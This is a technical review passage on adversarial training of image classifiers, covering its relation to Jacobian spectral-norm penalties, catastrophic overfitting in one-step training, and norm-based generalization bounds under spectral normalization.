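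The assumption also has to hold at every training image and at every stage of training. Two reviewers of the paper by Roth and colleagues objected to this, and one doubted that it holds at realistic budgets such as 8/255. An image network has many thousands of units, and the equality is no longer exact if even one switches within the budget. Roth and colleagues reply that the two methods should still nearly agree as long as the Jacobian stays roughly constant across the budget, which has to be tested experimentally. They did not extend the theorem to networks whose units switch, which is difficult because the effect of a switch depends on which other units are on and on the exact weights.

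Ordinary PGD also takes much shorter steps than the theorem assumes. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of a quarter of the budget. With steps of that relative size, an ℓ2 attack on the matrix above, from the same start, produces stretches of 5, 5.49, 5.85 and 6.12. In this example, the attack eventually reaches the same maximum as power iteration, but the finite step size leaves it 9% short after three steps.

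The theorem covers only $p$ and $q$ equal to 1, 2 or ∞. $p$ is restricted because PGD normalizes twice, once when it turns the gradient into a step and again when it projects a very long step back into the budget. For these three values, the second normalization changes nothing. For $p=3$, the first takes the square root of each entry's absolute value and the second takes the square root again, so the attack would follow a different direction from power iteration, which normalizes once. The value of $q$ doesn't cause this mismatch, since $q$ enters both procedures through the same formula for $u_k$.

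The choice of loss excludes standard PGD training, the most common method, because it never compares the logits of clean and attacked images. Adversarial logit pairing and TRADES are closer because they do make this comparison, but neither matches exactly. As one of the reviewers pointed out, logit pairing finds its attacked images with a standard attack rather than by maximizing the distance between the logits.

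TRADES has an approximate counterpart of the theorem, although Roth and colleagues do not derive it. It usually measures the difference between the two outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let $s$ be the vector of class probabilities on the clean image. For a small change $\delta$, the divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,(J\delta)^\top M\,(J\delta),\qquad M=\mathrm{diag}(s)-ss^\top ,$$

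and its maximum over an ℓ2 budget is $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|M^{1/2}J\|_2^2$. At small budgets, TRADES therefore also penalizes a spectral norm at the data, but of a Jacobian that the matrix $M$ has reweighted. The weighting ignores any change that raises all the logits equally, which is sensible because such a change does not affect the prediction. It also makes the penalty small where the network is very confident.

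### The cross-entropy loss

Most adversarial training uses the cross-entropy loss, $-\log s_y$, where $s_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. Roth and colleagues work out what their picture becomes in this case. The backward pass is unchanged. In place of the normalized output change $Jv_{k-1}$, however, the attacker now uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits:

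$$[u_k]_i=s_i-\mathbf 1\{i=y\}.$$

The output direction $u$ is the network's current predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the probabilities of three classes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first is correct, $u=(-0.4,\,0.3,\,0.1)$. The attacker looks for an input change that lowers the first logit and raises the others, mainly the second. If the attack continues until the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the direction becomes $(-0.6,\,0.5,\,0.1)$. The loss sets the direction at every step, and the Jacobian affects it only through the changing probabilities. In a targeted attack on a network with very large logits, the direction has 1 for the target class, −1 for the currently predicted class and zeros elsewhere, which Roth and colleagues call a "label flip" direction.

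So the attack no longer looks for the most stretched direction. For the small matrix, suppose the first class is correct. With two classes, the gradient always points along $(-1,1)$, whatever the probabilities are. The backward pass gives

$$J^\top\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\5\end{pmatrix},$$

so the best ℓ2 attack is $(1,5)/\sqrt{26}$, mostly a change to the second input. It stretches the vector by only 5.72, against 6.71 for the diagonal. But it reduces the margin by 5.10 per unit of input change, and the diagonal reduces it by only 4.24. The most stretched direction moves the logits further, but it spends part of the movement on raising both of them together.

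The same distinction applies to neural operators, networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) compares the operator norm of the Jacobian with a measure of how fast the squared error can grow. In its experiments, the second measure matched real attacks more closely, especially at small attack budgets.

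The two-class case also weakens the explanation of why one-step attacks fail. Since the output direction never changes, a single step of full size ε is already the best possible attack inside a linear region, and more steps add nothing. With more classes, the direction does change, but only as far as the probabilities do. For a small enough budget, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|J^\top(s-e_y)\|_{p^*},$$

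where $e_y$ has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The second term is exactly a penalty on the input gradient of the loss. At very small budgets, then, standard adversarial training and input-gradient penalties are the same method, and so is training with the fast gradient method. If longer attacks lead to more robust networks at ordinary budgets, the cause has to be something that this approximation leaves out, such as units that switch or probabilities that change within the budget.

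*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives a condition for when further steps matter. For an ℓ2 budget, and assuming that the loss is locally convex, the best change $\delta$ has length ε and points along the gradient at the attacked image $x+\delta$. The attacker can search for it by recomputing the gradient at each new position and stepping along it again. The search converges if

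$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x^2L\|}{\|\nabla_xL\|_2}<1 ,$$

where $\nabla_x^2L$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient turns. If this ratio is 0.1, recomputing the gradient after the first step moves the attack by at most a tenth of the budget, so one step is nearly enough. If the loss curves strongly, the first gradient may be a poor guide.

Under cross-entropy, the spectral norm of the Jacobian still bounds the gradient of the loss. The vector $s-e_y$ has ℓ2 length at most $\sqrt2$, so the gradient has length at most $\sqrt2\,\|J\|_2$. A small spectral norm at the training images therefore guarantees a small gradient there, but the reverse does not hold. Training on cross-entropy attacks can leave the Jacobian large in directions that don't help the attacker, and it does little to shrink the Jacobian at images that the network classifies with high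 confidence.

### The same procedure, not the exact norm

Even where the theorem applies, neither the attack nor the penalty necessarily finds the true operator norm. Roth and colleagues list how to compute the norm for each pair of $p$ and $q$:

| Attacker's budget | Output in ℓ1 | Output in ℓ2 | Output in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest ℓ1 norm of a column | largest ℓ2 norm of a column | largest absolute entry |
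| ℓ2 | NP-hard | largest singular value | largest ℓ2 norm of a row |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | largest ℓ1 norm of a row |

No known method computes the three NP-hard norms quickly for every matrix. One of these norms combines the common ℓ∞ budget with an ℓ2 distance between logits. Its maximum always lies at a corner of the budget, where every input value changes by the full amount, but the budget for a CIFAR-10 image has $2^{3072}$ corners.

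The iteration can get stuck at a suboptimal corner. With an ℓ∞ budget, the small matrix maps $(1,1)$ to a vector of length 9.49 and $(1,-1)$ to one of length only 3.16. If the attack starts from $(1,-1)$, the forward pass gives $(3,-1)$, the backward pass gives a multiple of $(5,-5)$, and taking signs returns $(1,-1)$. The attack therefore stays there, although $(1,1)$ would move the logits three times as far. If it starts from a uniformly random point within the budget, it gets stuck 10% of the time.

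The iteration can also fail when the norm is easy to compute. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, ran it for the (2,∞)-norm on a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The correct value is 2, the length of the longer row. For $q=\infty$, the forward pass keeps only the largest output. If the random start makes the second output larger, which happens with probability 0.295, the iteration stays on the second row and returns 1. Tsyganov and colleagues point out that Roth and colleagues do not prove convergence for this norm. The method Tsyganov and colleagues propose uses random vectors of ones and minus ones to estimate the diagonal entries of $JJ^\top$, which are the squared row lengths. With enough random vectors, it finds the exact norm with high probability.

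Power iteration estimates the spectral norm much more reliably than the other operator norms. It converges to the largest singular value from almost every starting point when that value is strictly larger than the second. For the other norms, the estimate is only a lower bound, and training can reduce it while the true norm stays large. Adversarial training under the theorem's conditions has the same weakness, because its attack is the same iteration and misses the same directions.

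## Does that equivalence hold in trained networks?

The theorem assumes that a network is exactly linear within the attacker's budget, which is unlikely for an image classifier at realistic budgets. Roth and colleagues therefore compared networks trained adversarially with networks trained using the Jacobian penalty, and found that the two behaved similarly near the images. This similarity depends on the networks staying nearly linear there, and adversarial training with a single attack step can suddenly destroy that near-linearity.

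### Networks matched for clean accuracy

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and two networks with batch normalization: a plain seven-layer convolutional network and WRN-28-10, a 28-layer wide residual network. Roth and colleagues set the training budget to the smallest value at which an attack fooled the ordinary network on almost every image, which was 1.75 for ℓ2 attacks and 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks. The attack took ten PGD steps, each a fifth of the budget long, to increase the cross-entropy loss. The theorem assumes a different loss and step size, so the experiments test whether the equivalence holds outside the theorem's strict conditions.

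Roth and colleagues started the penalized networks from an ordinary trained network, then searched for the penalty strength, learning rate and training time that gave roughly the same clean accuracy as adversarial training. Matching clean accuracy matters because a method can often gain robustness by giving it up. The table shows the clean accuracies in percent.

| Training method | Seven-layer network | WRN-28-10 |
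|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 attacks | 83.6 | 91.8 |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm | 84.6 | 91.3 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ attacks | 82.9 | – |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's (∞,2)-norm | 83.0 | – |
| Penalty on the layers' spectral norms | 81.5 | – |

The last row is the global penalty of Yoshida and Miyato, which depends only on the weights.

As the attack budget grew, the adversarially trained networks and those with the Jacobian penalty lost accuracy at about the same rate, and both were far more robust than the ordinary network. The global penalty hardly helped. The pattern was the same for ℓ∞ attacks and on SVHN. The Jacobian penalty takes about as much computing time as PGD training.

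### What changed around the images

To see why the two methods gave similar robustness, Roth and colleagues measured the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer at 200 test images and at attacked copies of them. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both made the singular values much smaller, while the global penalty barely changed them.

They also compared the direction of each attack with the singular directions of the Jacobian. In every trained network, the attacks pointed mostly along the directions that the Jacobian stretches most, and aligned less and less with lower-ranked directions. The power-iteration picture predicts this, even though the attack maximized cross-entropy rather than the distance between outputs. The alignment weakened as the attack budget grew, because the Jacobian at the image describes the network less accurately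 farther from that image.

The most relevant measurement for the theorem is how far the network departs from its linear approximation. For a change $z$, the error is

$$\|\Phi(x+z)-\Phi(x)-J z\|_2 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the output of the last hidden layer and $J$ its Jacobian at $x$. For the adversarially trained and the Jacobian-penalized networks, this error stayed small up to the training budget, even in the direction of an attack. The ordinary network departed from linearity much sooner, and its largest singular value grew quickly as the input moved away from the image.

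The regions in which no ReLU switches also became larger around the images, but not around random inputs far from the data. Both methods therefore act mainly near the images. The theorem's other unrealistic condition, an infinitely long attack step, seems to matter little in practice. When Roth and colleagues trained with longer attack steps, robust accuracy rose at first and then stayed about the same, even for very long steps.

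Using these results to support the theorem is somewhat circular, because the trained networks come close to meeting its main condition as a result of the training it describes. The penalized networks started from an ordinary network, which doesn't meet the condition, so the two methods can't have been equivalent at that point. The measurements support the weaker claim that the methods are approximately equivalent towards the end of training.

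### How much the similar curves prove

Two networks can have the same accuracy at every budget and still fail on different images. Roth and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of the two objectives, found that they could shift smoothly from one to the other, and took this as confirmation that the methods are equivalent. But mixing two different methods that happen to work equally well could give the same result. The networks' similar singular values and linearity are better evidence, because they describe how the networks respond, not just how often they err. A more direct test would be to check whether the two networks misclassify the same attacked images.

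The penalty was probably also closer to adversarial training than its name suggests. Roth and colleagues describe two ways to compute it. One penalizes the squared spectral norm itself, and the other penalizes

$$\|f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $v$ is the most stretched direction at $x$. They found the second version slightly more stable, and they list a value of ε = 1.75 among the penalty's settings, which suggests that they used it. This version runs the network on an altered image at the edge of the attacker's budget, so it can also penalize changes that the Jacobian at $x$ misses. If so, the experiments show that two ways of choosing an altered image work about equally well. They say less about whether shrinking the Jacobian at the image itself is enough.

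The evaluation was weak by later standards. Roth and colleagues checked that their conclusions held with more than ten attack steps, but more steps of the same attack do not replace a varied set of attacks such as AutoAttack. A stronger test would change the ranking only if PGD missed more adversarial examples for one method than for the other, which the experiments don't rule out.

### Why the global penalty failed

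Roth and colleagues say the global penalty failed because it does not depend on the data. They ruled out poor norm estimates from using a single round of power iteration per update, since ten rounds made no difference. Batch normalization remains a possible explanation, because it can undo any reduction in the scale of the weights. This is an inference, since they did not repeat the experiment without it.

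Batch normalization cancelling the penalty can't be the full explanation, because clean accuracy would then have stayed near 93.5%, but it fell by 12 points. The penalty may have acted mostly on the last layer, which has no batch normalization after it and isn't included in the experiment's singular values. It may also have disrupted training by changing the size of the gradients.

*Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* reports a related experiment that does vary batch normalization. The experiment used ordinary training on a ResNet-18 that averages the outputs of its skip path and its branch, and it clipped the layers' singular values at 1 instead of penalizing them. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack, under a 50-step PGD attack, and under the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the input that causes a misclassification.

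| Network | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 94.8 | 22.2 | 13.9 |
| Convolutions clipped | 95.3 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Convolutions and batch normalization clipped separately | 90.6 | 26.0 | 41.5 |
| Each convolution clipped together with its batch normalization | 94.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Convolutions clipped, batch normalization removed | 92.1 | 41.4 | 56.3 |

Clipping the convolutions alone barely helped against PGD because it didn't limit the effect of the batch normalization that followed. In the trained network, the convolutions had a measured norm of 1, but some had much larger norms when combined with their batch normalization. In a small test network, the norm of the batch normalization layers grew as the clipping became tighter, and removing those layers raised accuracy under PGD from 24.5% to 41.4%.

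The middle rows complicate this explanation. Clipping batch normalization as well keeps it from offsetting the clipping of the other layers, but accuracy under PGD rose only to 26.0%. Removing batch normalization may therefore help for another reason, but the comparison has no unclipped network without it to test this. The attack also seems mild, since the undefended network still classified 22% of the images correctly. The experiment makes it plausible that batch normalization weakened Roth and colleagues' global penalty, but it doesn't show by how much.

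### When one attack step is not enough

Adversarial training would need far less computation if one attack step were enough. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes an earlier shortcut, "free" adversarial training, which reuses each batch several times. It still took more than ten hours to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, while ordinary training takes minutes. Training with the fast gradient method is quicker than "free" training, but it can fail abruptly.

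Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a failure in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so training seemed to be improving. Wong and colleagues had named this kind of failure "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*.

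A one-step attack is the best possible one if the gradient of the loss is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with the average cosine

$$\mathbb E\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

where η is a random change within the budget. The value is 1 if the loss is linear there and about 0 if the gradients at the two points are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data, as robustness disappeared.

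An example with one input shows what can go wrong. Suppose a change δ alters the loss by

$$0.1\,\delta + 10\,\phi(-\delta-0.1),$$

where φ is the ReLU, and the budget is 0.2. The gradient at δ = 0 is 0.1, so a one-step attack moves to the right and raises the loss by 0.02. Moving left lowers the loss slightly until the ReLU switches on at −0.1. After that, the loss climbs steeply and ends 0.98 above its starting value. One-step training responds only to the increase of 0.02.

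Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average one-step loss, so one step worked almost as well as many while the network was nearly linear. One-step training failed when the Jacobian began to vary within the perturbation budget, and more rounds of power iteration at the original image would not have corrected that. This matters for the theorem because it suggests a different reason for the failure than the one Roth and colleagues gave, which was that one round of power iteration is too few to find the most stretched direction.

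Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that even a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters can collapse in this way. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, so a small random change to the image switched many ReLUs on or off. When they set this filter to zero, the cosine rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

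Starting the one-step attack from a random point, as Wong and colleagues proposed, raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. To test this, they left out the random start and shortened the step from 8/255 to 7/255. When they stopped training before any collapse, they got 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full step and no random start.

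More attack steps make a collapse less likely, but PGD training with two steps also failed at larger budgets. With ten steps, the network remained robust at every budget tested, up to 16/255. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) similarly found that multi-step TRADES keeps the departure from linearity negligible throughout training. Multi-step attacks probably preserve near-linearity because, unlike one-step attacks, they can find and penalize the places where the network departs from it.

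### Following the collapse batch by batch

To see how the collapse happens, Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated one-step training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights many times per epoch. The collapse took about 75 batches. Over an interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The linear approximation began to fail before robustness did, since the directions of the one-step attack and of PGD had started to diverge 200 to 300 batches earlier, with their cosine falling from 0.79 to 0.32.

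Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which remained robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the training loss puts almost no pressure on the weights to recover robustness. His remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. Combined with a stronger one-step method, this prevented the collapse in all his runs and reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

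That stronger method tests the operator-norm idea. It penalizes the squared distance between the logits of the clean and the attacked image, and a measure of how these differences vary across the batch. In a linear region, the first penalty limits how far the Jacobian stretches the attack direction. Without the resets, half of the CIFAR-10 runs still collapsed. Evidently, penalizing the stretch in a direction found by one step doesn't keep the network linear enough for that direction to remain the right one.

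The collapse also shows that weak attacks can overstate robustness. After the collapse, the network had 86% accuracy against a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, although ten-step PGD defeated it. Near-linearity is a reason to trust gradient attacks, so robustness figures are most doubtful for networks that are no longer nearly linear.

Two other accounts describe what the collapsed network has learned. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare it to a network with a backdoor, where a hidden pattern in the input triggers a particular response. The one-step perturbation would then act as a weak trigger that reveals the class, which fits the high accuracy on one-step attacks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network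 almost completely loses features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with the breakdown of linearity, since they concern what the network uses to classify, not the shape of its loss function.

### Penalties on curvature and on the Jacobian

If linearity is what one-step training lacks, a penalty can try to supply it. For an ℓ∞ budget, the loss under attack satisfies

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\le\; L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1+\gamma ,$$

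$$\gamma=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big| .$$

The middle term on the right of the first line measures how steep the loss is at the image, and γ measures how far the loss departs from a straight line within the budget. In the one-input example, the steepness term is only 0.02 but γ is 1. A Jacobian penalty at the image controls the steepness term but can leave γ large.

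Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own penalty, GradAlign, adds one minus the cosine between the two gradients to the loss. The penalty doesn't depend on the gradients' length, so a function with a slope of 1,000 everywhere incurs none. Training against the one-step attack has to find and reduce the steepness, while GradAlign keeps that attack accurate. With GradAlign, one-step training did not collapse even at a budget of 32/255, and its robustness came close to that of ten-step PGD, but it takes about three times as long as plain one-step training.

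Two earlier penalties were meant to replace adversarial training. CURE, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in 2019, penalizes curvature by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient at a point in the direction of a one-step attack. Local linearity regularization, from Qin and colleagues in the same year, estimates γ with an iterative search and penalizes the result, which takes about as much computation as PGD training. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, neither method produces more robust networks than standard adversarial training. They also report that well-tuned two-step PGD training beat two-step local linearity regularization.

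High linearity might be sufficient to avoid a collapse, but it wasn't necessary in the simple network tested in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021). Sivashankar also tried a penalty, inspired by Parseval networks, that pushes the weight matrices towards orthogonality. The link between linearity and robustness is strong in the networks that researchers have studied most, but it doesn't necessarily hold in every network.

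Penalties on the size of the Jacobian are older. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) derived a penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm at each training image, but used the Frobenius norm instead because it considered the exact computation too slow. With ten classes, the Jacobian has at most ten nonzero singular values, so its Frobenius norm is at most $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times its spectral norm. *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (2022) uses the same relation in the other direction, minimizing the spectral norm to shrink the whole matrix. It also applies the method to second derivatives, which describe curvature.

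*Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (Johansson, Engsner and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these penalties, including one on the spectral norm of the Jacobian, estimated with one round of power iteration. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 90.2% with this penalty, 90.2% with a Frobenius penalty, 89.4% with a penalty on the layers' norms and 88.6% with no penalty. Robustness was tested only on two sets of small greyscale images, one of Japanese characters and one of clothing. The spectral penalty did best against PGD on the characters, but no method was best in every test.

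Even the penalty on the layers' norms performed best in at least one of these attack tests. Johansson and colleagues attacked a small network without batch normalization, so this result fits the suspicion that batch normalization weakened the same penalty in Roth and colleagues' experiments. The easier images and different attack settings could also explain the result.

Johansson and colleagues also measured how far each image lay from the nearest decision boundary, and found that a greater distance did not reliably mean more robustness. But they searched in random directions, so they could have missed close boundaries that an attacker would find. A network can have distant boundaries in nearly all directions and a very close one in the direction that its Jacobian stretches most. Johansson and colleagues did not compare any of the penalties with adversarial training, so the closest comparison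 of the two approaches is still the one by Roth and colleagues.

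## Does adding spectral normalization improve adversarial training?

Farnia and colleagues found that capping the layers' spectral norms made most adversarially trained networks more accurate on attacked test images, often by 5 to 13 percentage points. But the networks without the cap had no protection against overfitting. Adversarial training now routinely includes weight decay and early stopping, which also reduce overfitting, so the cap may add much less to a modern network.

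### The gap between training and test images

Farnia and colleagues trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 PGD attacks until it classified 99% of the attacked training images correctly, but it reached only 50% on attacked test images. An AlexNet trained without attacks reached 100% on unaltered training images and 79% on unaltered test images. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore 49 points with attacks and 21 points without them. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, found a similar contrast in VGG-19, a plain 19-layer network, whose gap on CIFAR-10 was 51 points with attacks and 9 points without them.

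A large enough network can memorize its training images without learning anything that carries over to new ones. To see how easily this happens, Farnia and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, which a network can only memorize. Adversarial training slowed the memorization only slightly, while spectral normalization made it much harder. With a well-chosen cap on the operator norm, the network struggled to learn random labels but did as well on the real ones as it had without the cap, or better.

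### A bound that grows with the layers' norms

Farnia and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect this. They extended a bound on test error that Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues had proved in 2017 for ordinary training. Let $N$ be the number of training images, $B$ the largest ℓ2 length of an input, $K$ the number of layers and $h$ the largest number of units in a layer. Then, with high probability and leaving out a small logarithmic term,

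$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \hat L_\gamma + C\sqrt{\frac{B^2K^2h\ln(Kh)\;\Phi}{\gamma^2 N}},\qquad \Phi=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|_2^2\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|_2^2}.$$

Here $\hat L_\gamma$ is the share of training images with a margin of at most γ, and $C$ is a constant. The square-root term limits how much worse the network can do on new images.

The proof depends on how much random noise can be added to the weights without changing the logits much. If heavy noise hardly changes them, the network's behaviour cannot depend on fine details of the weights, so the network cannot have stored much about individual training images. A general theorem called PAC-Bayes turns this idea into a bound that grows with $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the vector of all the weights and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

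The layers' norms determine how large σ can be. If every layer has norm β, the other $K-1$ layers can amplify the noise in any one layer by up to $\beta^{K-1}$. To keep each logit within γ/4 of its old value, σ therefore has to shrink in proportion to $\gamma/(B\beta^{K-1})$. Substituting this into $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ gives a term proportional to

$$\frac{B^2\,\beta^{2(K-1)}\sum_k\|W_k\|_F^2}{\gamma^2} ,$$

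which is $B^2\Phi/\gamma^2$ for layers of equal norm.

The product in Φ grows very quickly with the layers' norms. Eight layers of norm 1.6 give $1.6^{16}\approx1{,}800$, and eight layers of norm 3 give $3^{16}\approx43$ million. After the square root, the second network's bound is about 150 times the first's, if everything else is equal. The sum in Φ doesn't change when normalization divides a whole matrix by one number, because both norms in each fraction shrink by the same factor.

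However, everything else is rarely equal. In a $K$-layer ReLU network without offsets, halving every layer's weights divides the product of the norms, the logits and the margins all by $2^K$. The bound stays the same, because the same training images pass a margin threshold γ that is $2^K$ times smaller. As with certified robustness, a cap on the norms improves the bound only if training under it preserves the margins better than rescaling would.

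A small Lipschitz constant alone would not give a useful bound of this kind. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) reviews results for all functions with Lipschitz constant $L$ on inputs with $n$ entries. The capacity of this set, a measure of how many different patterns its functions can fit, grows as $(L/\gamma)^n$. For CIFAR-10 images and $L/\gamma$ of only 2, this is $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits. The bound above is smaller because it uses the network's layered structure as well as its sensitivity to the input.

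### What the attack adds

The proof is harder for attacked images because they depend on the weights. Noise in the weights changes the gradient of the loss, so an attack that follows this gradient produces a different image.

For example, suppose the gradient at an image is $(0.01,0)$ and the noise changes it by $(-0.02,0)$. A one-step attack with budget ε then moves the image left instead of right, so the attacked image shifts by 2ε. If the gradient were $(1,0)$, the same noise would not change its direction. Farnia and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient of the loss has norm at least κ. The attacked image then moves by at most ε/κ times the size of the change in the gradient.

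For the fast gradient method, the product of squared norms in Φ gets an additional factor:

$$\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|_2\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\prod_{j=1}^{i}\|W_j\|_2\Big)^2 .$$

With eight layers of norm 1.6 and κ equal to ε, the bracketed expression is about 4,800, so the bound on the gap is that many times as large as without an attack. For PGD, the expression contains a power that grows with the number of steps. With 15 steps and the budget that Farnia and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, that power alone is about $10^{26}$ for the same eight layers, even with the largest κ that the other assumptions allow.

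Farnia and colleagues point out that the additional term vanishes if the norms are small enough. But κ has to shrink along with the norms, because under their assumptions the gradient of the loss can't be longer than the product of the norms. So with eight layers of norm 0.5, the term is still at least about ε, even though the network shrinks any change in its input by a factor of at least 256.

The condition on κ is also hard to meet. It has to hold for every label and at every point within the budget of any possible image, so a single local maximum or minimum of the loss in this region violates it. Farnia and colleagues took the gradients of normalized networks at the training images as a sign that the condition holds, but those measurements don't cover the rest of the region. Their theorems also require an activation with a smooth slope, such as ELU or tanh, which excludes ReLU. This restriction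 seems to matter little in practice, since the ELU and ReLU versions of AlexNet gave similar results.

### Later bounds

Xiao and colleagues removed the condition on the gradient by considering the worst-case margin, the lowest margin any change to the image within the budget can produce. Suppose that noise in the weights changes the margin at any fixed image by at most 0.1, and that the worst-case margin with the noisy weights is 0.5, at some attacked image $a$. With the original weights, the margin at $a$ is at most 0.6, so the worst-case margin is also at most 0.6. The same argument works in the other direction, so the worst-case margin changes by at most 0.1, however far the noise moves the attacked image.

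Replacing $B$ with $B+\varepsilon$, the largest possible length of an attacked input, then extends the ordinary bound to attacked images. The extended bound holds for ReLU networks under any ℓ2 attack within the budget, including attacks stronger than PGD. The same argument gives versions for other kinds of attack and for simple residual networks.

At the budget that Farnia and colleagues used, this change raises the bound by at most 5%, so it can't explain why the gap under attack is several times wider. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the weights explain the wider gap, because adversarial training leads to a larger Φ. They computed the bounds for VGG-19 networks on three datasets, including CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

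| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap, ordinary training | 1.1% | 9.2% | 23.6% |
| Bound, ordinary training | $1.3\times10^{4}$ | $1.3\times10^{9}$ | $3.4\times10^{11}$ |
| Measured gap, adversarial training | 9.7% | 51.4% | 78.8% |
| Bound, adversarial training | $3.2\times10^{4}$ | $6.0\times10^{10}$ | $1.7\times10^{13}$ |

All of these bounds exceed 100%, the largest possible gap, so none of them can predict accuracy. To bring the CIFAR-10 bound under attack below 1 with the same margins, each of the 19 layers would need a norm about 3.7 times smaller. Farnia and colleagues report that normalization tightened their own bounds by a factor of about $10^5$ for AlexNet, but a reduction of that size would still leave this CIFAR-10 bound in the hundreds of thousands.

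Although the bound is far too large, it rises with the gap within each dataset. It doesn't rank networks correctly across datasets, however. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and adversarial training on MNIST have nearly the same gap, but their bounds differ by a factor of about 40,000. The comparison also doesn't show that larger norms cause the wider gap, because the bound combines the norms with the margins, and adversarial training typically makes the margins smaller.

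Other proof techniques have not produced a better norm-based bound. Xiao and colleagues review results for linear classifiers, including one by Yin and colleagues from 2019, and for two-layer networks. For deep networks, these techniques either replaced the attacked loss with a simpler one or gave bounds well above those for ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues also mention a 2023 bound by Mustafa and colleagues that is small enough to be informative, but it applies to networks with random weights. The theory gives a reason to try smaller norms, but experiments are needed to measure how much they improve accuracy.

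### Results on 42 combinations

Farnia and colleagues trained networks with and without spectral normalization on 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method. Ten used ordinary training and 32 used one of three attacks: the fast gradient method, PGD, or WRM, which replaces the fixed limit on the size of the change to the input with a penalty on its squared size. They tested each network against the attack it was trained on. The table shows their PGD results on CIFAR-10 as percentage accuracy on attacked images. The perceptrons are fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 512 units.

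| Network | Budget | Training, no cap | Training, with cap | Test, no cap | Test, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ℓ2 | 99 | 92 | 50 | 62 |
| AlexNet | ℓ∞ | 99 | 86 | 44 | 54 |
| AlexNet with ELU | ℓ2 | 98 | 88 | 53 | 61 |
| Inception | ℓ2 | 99 | 100 | 53 | 58 |
| Inception | ℓ∞ | 98 | 62 | 48 | 56 |
| ResNet | ℓ2 | 99 | 100 | 49 | 55 |
| ResNet | ℓ∞ | 98 | 72 | 44 | 53 |
| One-layer perceptron | ℓ2 | 57 | 55 | 36 | 46 |
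| Two-layer perceptron | ℓ2 | 93 | 66 | 35 | 48 |

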